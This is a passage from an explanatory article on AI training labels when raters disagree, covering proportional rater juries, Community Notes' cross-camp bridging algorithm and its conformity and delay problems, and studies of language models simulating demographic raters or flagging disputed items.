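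Proportional representation suits a dispute over values, because there is no answer key and the people affected have a claim to be heard. When the dispute is over a fact, it can amount to settling the fact by vote. If group 1 puts the chance of blocking at 75 percent and group 2 at 40 percent, as before, a twelve-seat jury with four seats for group 1 averages just under 52 percent, so the recorded label is "blocked". If group 1 has three seats, the average drops to just under 49 percent and the label becomes "not blocked".

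Gordon and colleagues include misinformation and medical diagnosis among their intended tasks, although they tested only toxicity. One defense of using juries for such tasks is that the developer chooses the jurors and can favor expertise. The researchers suggest giving more weight to doctors with relevant training when doctors disagree about a scan, and they point out that members of a targeted group may know more about insults against it. Both are reasons to consult people who have relevant information, which doesn't require seats in proportion to population. For example, a rater from Jaipur can explain Indian traffic law to eleven American jurors, and her answer shouldn't lose just because they outnumber her.

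A jury produces one verdict, even on questions of value. *Hidden Consensus* cautions that methods meant to represent diverse raters can choose a single answer and discard other acceptable ones. For a perception gap, individual annotators' labels mainly help a developer see which disagreements to investigate.

### Looking for agreement across camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, formerly Twitter, looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the model that decides which notes the public sees:

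rating = mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

- **The mean** is the same for every rating.
- **The rater intercept** is how generous this rater is in general.
- **The note intercept** is how helpful people find the note after the model has accounted for everything else.
- **The two factors** place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

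The model receives no labels showing which side a rater is on. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings, fitting its predictions to them as closely as possible while penalizing large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a version that penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so the model tends to attribute a high rating to shared viewpoint when it can. A note normally needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly.

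An invented example shows why the program uses the intercept instead of the average rating. Suppose the mean is 0.4 and all raters are equally generous. Nine in ten raters belong to camp R, with a factor of 1, and the rest belong to camp L, with a factor of −1.

| | Note intercept | Note factor | Camp R's rating | Camp L's rating | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
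| Note 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

Both notes have high averages, but note 2's is high because camp R is large. Note 2's intercept is far below 0.40, so only note 1 appears. With this method, unlike with a majority vote or a jury, adding more raters from the camp that already likes a note can't make it appear.

A developer could use this kind of intercept as a training label, so that a summary would score well only if both camps rated it well. AI systems already write some notes, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the note intercept to measure how helpful those notes are.

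*Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, cites research that found that notes rated helpful tended to be accurate in at least some subject areas. It also points out that the algorithm can't correct for what contributors leave out.

Agreement between camps does not prove that a note is true. A false note would have a high intercept if both camps believed it, and a true note may have a low one if one camp refuses to accept it. For example, if protesters did block the door and their supporters deny it, a note that reports the blocking could stay hidden. Raters also judge helpfulness, which depends on tone and relevance as well as truth. The rater factor can reflect differences in both perception and values, so the model reduces the influence of both without distinguishing between them.

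The standard model also places viewpoints on a single line. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid overfitting and expects to add dimensions as its data grow. If the line runs from the political left to the right, it may not capture disputes that divide people by nationality or religion.

The program's rules may also encourage people to agree. In September 2022, it began to reward contributors whose ratings matched the final outcome, and contributors needed a high enough score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 raters active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their estimated alignment with a note fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

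The researchers interpret the falling correlation as strategic conformity. On its own, it could also mean that raters had become less partisan, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in late October 2022 could have affected who took part and how they behaved. But the researchers found that existing users shifted more than new ones, which fits their explanation. If they are right, agreement across camps is weaker evidence, because some raters are predicting the result instead of reporting what they think.

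One proposed method weights raters by consistency. It first removes the effects of the note and of the rater's generosity and viewpoint, then gives more weight to raters whose remaining errors vary little. A rater can therefore disagree with the majority without losing influence. The method predicted new ratings better than the existing algorithm, but that doesn't show that it identifies the truth better, because a rater who consistently repeats a false belief is also easy to predict.

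Requiring broad agreement also leaves many notes unpublished. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) counts 529,847 notes that passed every other core test but fell short of the required intercept. The penalty on intercepts has about the same effect as giving every new note nine ratings of zero helpfulness. On a simple calculation, a note whose real ratings point to an intercept of 0.6 would need about 18 of them to reach 0.40, while one at 0.45 would need about 72. Delay makes notes less effective on social media. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which a note attached within 12 hours halved reposts, while one attached after about 48 hours reduced them by less than 10 percent. A developer training a model can wait longer but would have to pay for enough ratings from each camp.

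### Using language models as raters or to find disputed items

Human raters are expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of a particular group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They compared the probabilities a model gave to five possible ratings with the ratings that people in each group had given. The score is:

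s = 1 − (distance between the two distributions)/4

The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the distributions match perfectly, and 0 means they put all their probability at opposite ends of the scale.

A Llama model predicted how people would rate the offensiveness of one comment about abortion laws. When the prompt didn't describe a rater, the model's predictions scored about 0.76 for agreement with the ratings of four men and 0.64 for agreement with those of four women. Describing a man in the prompt raised agreement with the men to 0.91. Describing a woman raised agreement with the women only to 0.67, because the model assigned a probability of 84 percent to "not offensive at all", a rating that only two of the four women had given.

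Across the three tasks, models given no demographic profile matched white and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile tended to move them closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially on offensiveness. A developer who used profiles to represent missing raters could therefore represent them less well than with no profile. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a prompt can also reduce agreement with people.

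Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict if most raters in each of their four cultural quadrants would call an item unsafe. They fine-tuned two models and prompted two others, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash. The models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe" on two datasets, but not consistently on the third, D3, which was the only one with ratings from all four quadrants. These were fairly small models, so the result doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

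The models were more useful for choosing which items people should review. The researchers fine-tuned models to distinguish items that only one quadrant considered unsafe from items that every quadrant considered safe. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines the share of one-quadrant items the model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. The test used about equal numbers of each kind, so flagging every item would have scored about 0.67. The improvement was statistically significant but small.

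Even a small improvement could save work. Suppose a model finds 75 percent of sensitive items and wrongly flags 33 percent of the rest, which would give an F1 of about 0.72 in such a test. In a batch of 1,000 items with 110 sensitive ones, it would flag about 376 items and catch about 83 of the sensitive ones. Reviewing 376 randomly chosen items would catch about 41. This estimate assumes the model has the same error rates on ordinary items, many of which the test left out.

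These models learned from final safety labels, so the developer would still have to ask reviewers about facts and values separately. A model trained on separate factual labels might identify perception gaps directly, but the developer would first need a dataset with those labels.

A model's uncertainty is another possible warning sign. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four content moderation datasets and found that all four became less certain as human raters disagreed more. But when models chose a label that no human rater had given, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones. A developer who asks people to review only the items a model is unsure about could therefore miss some of its worst mistakes.
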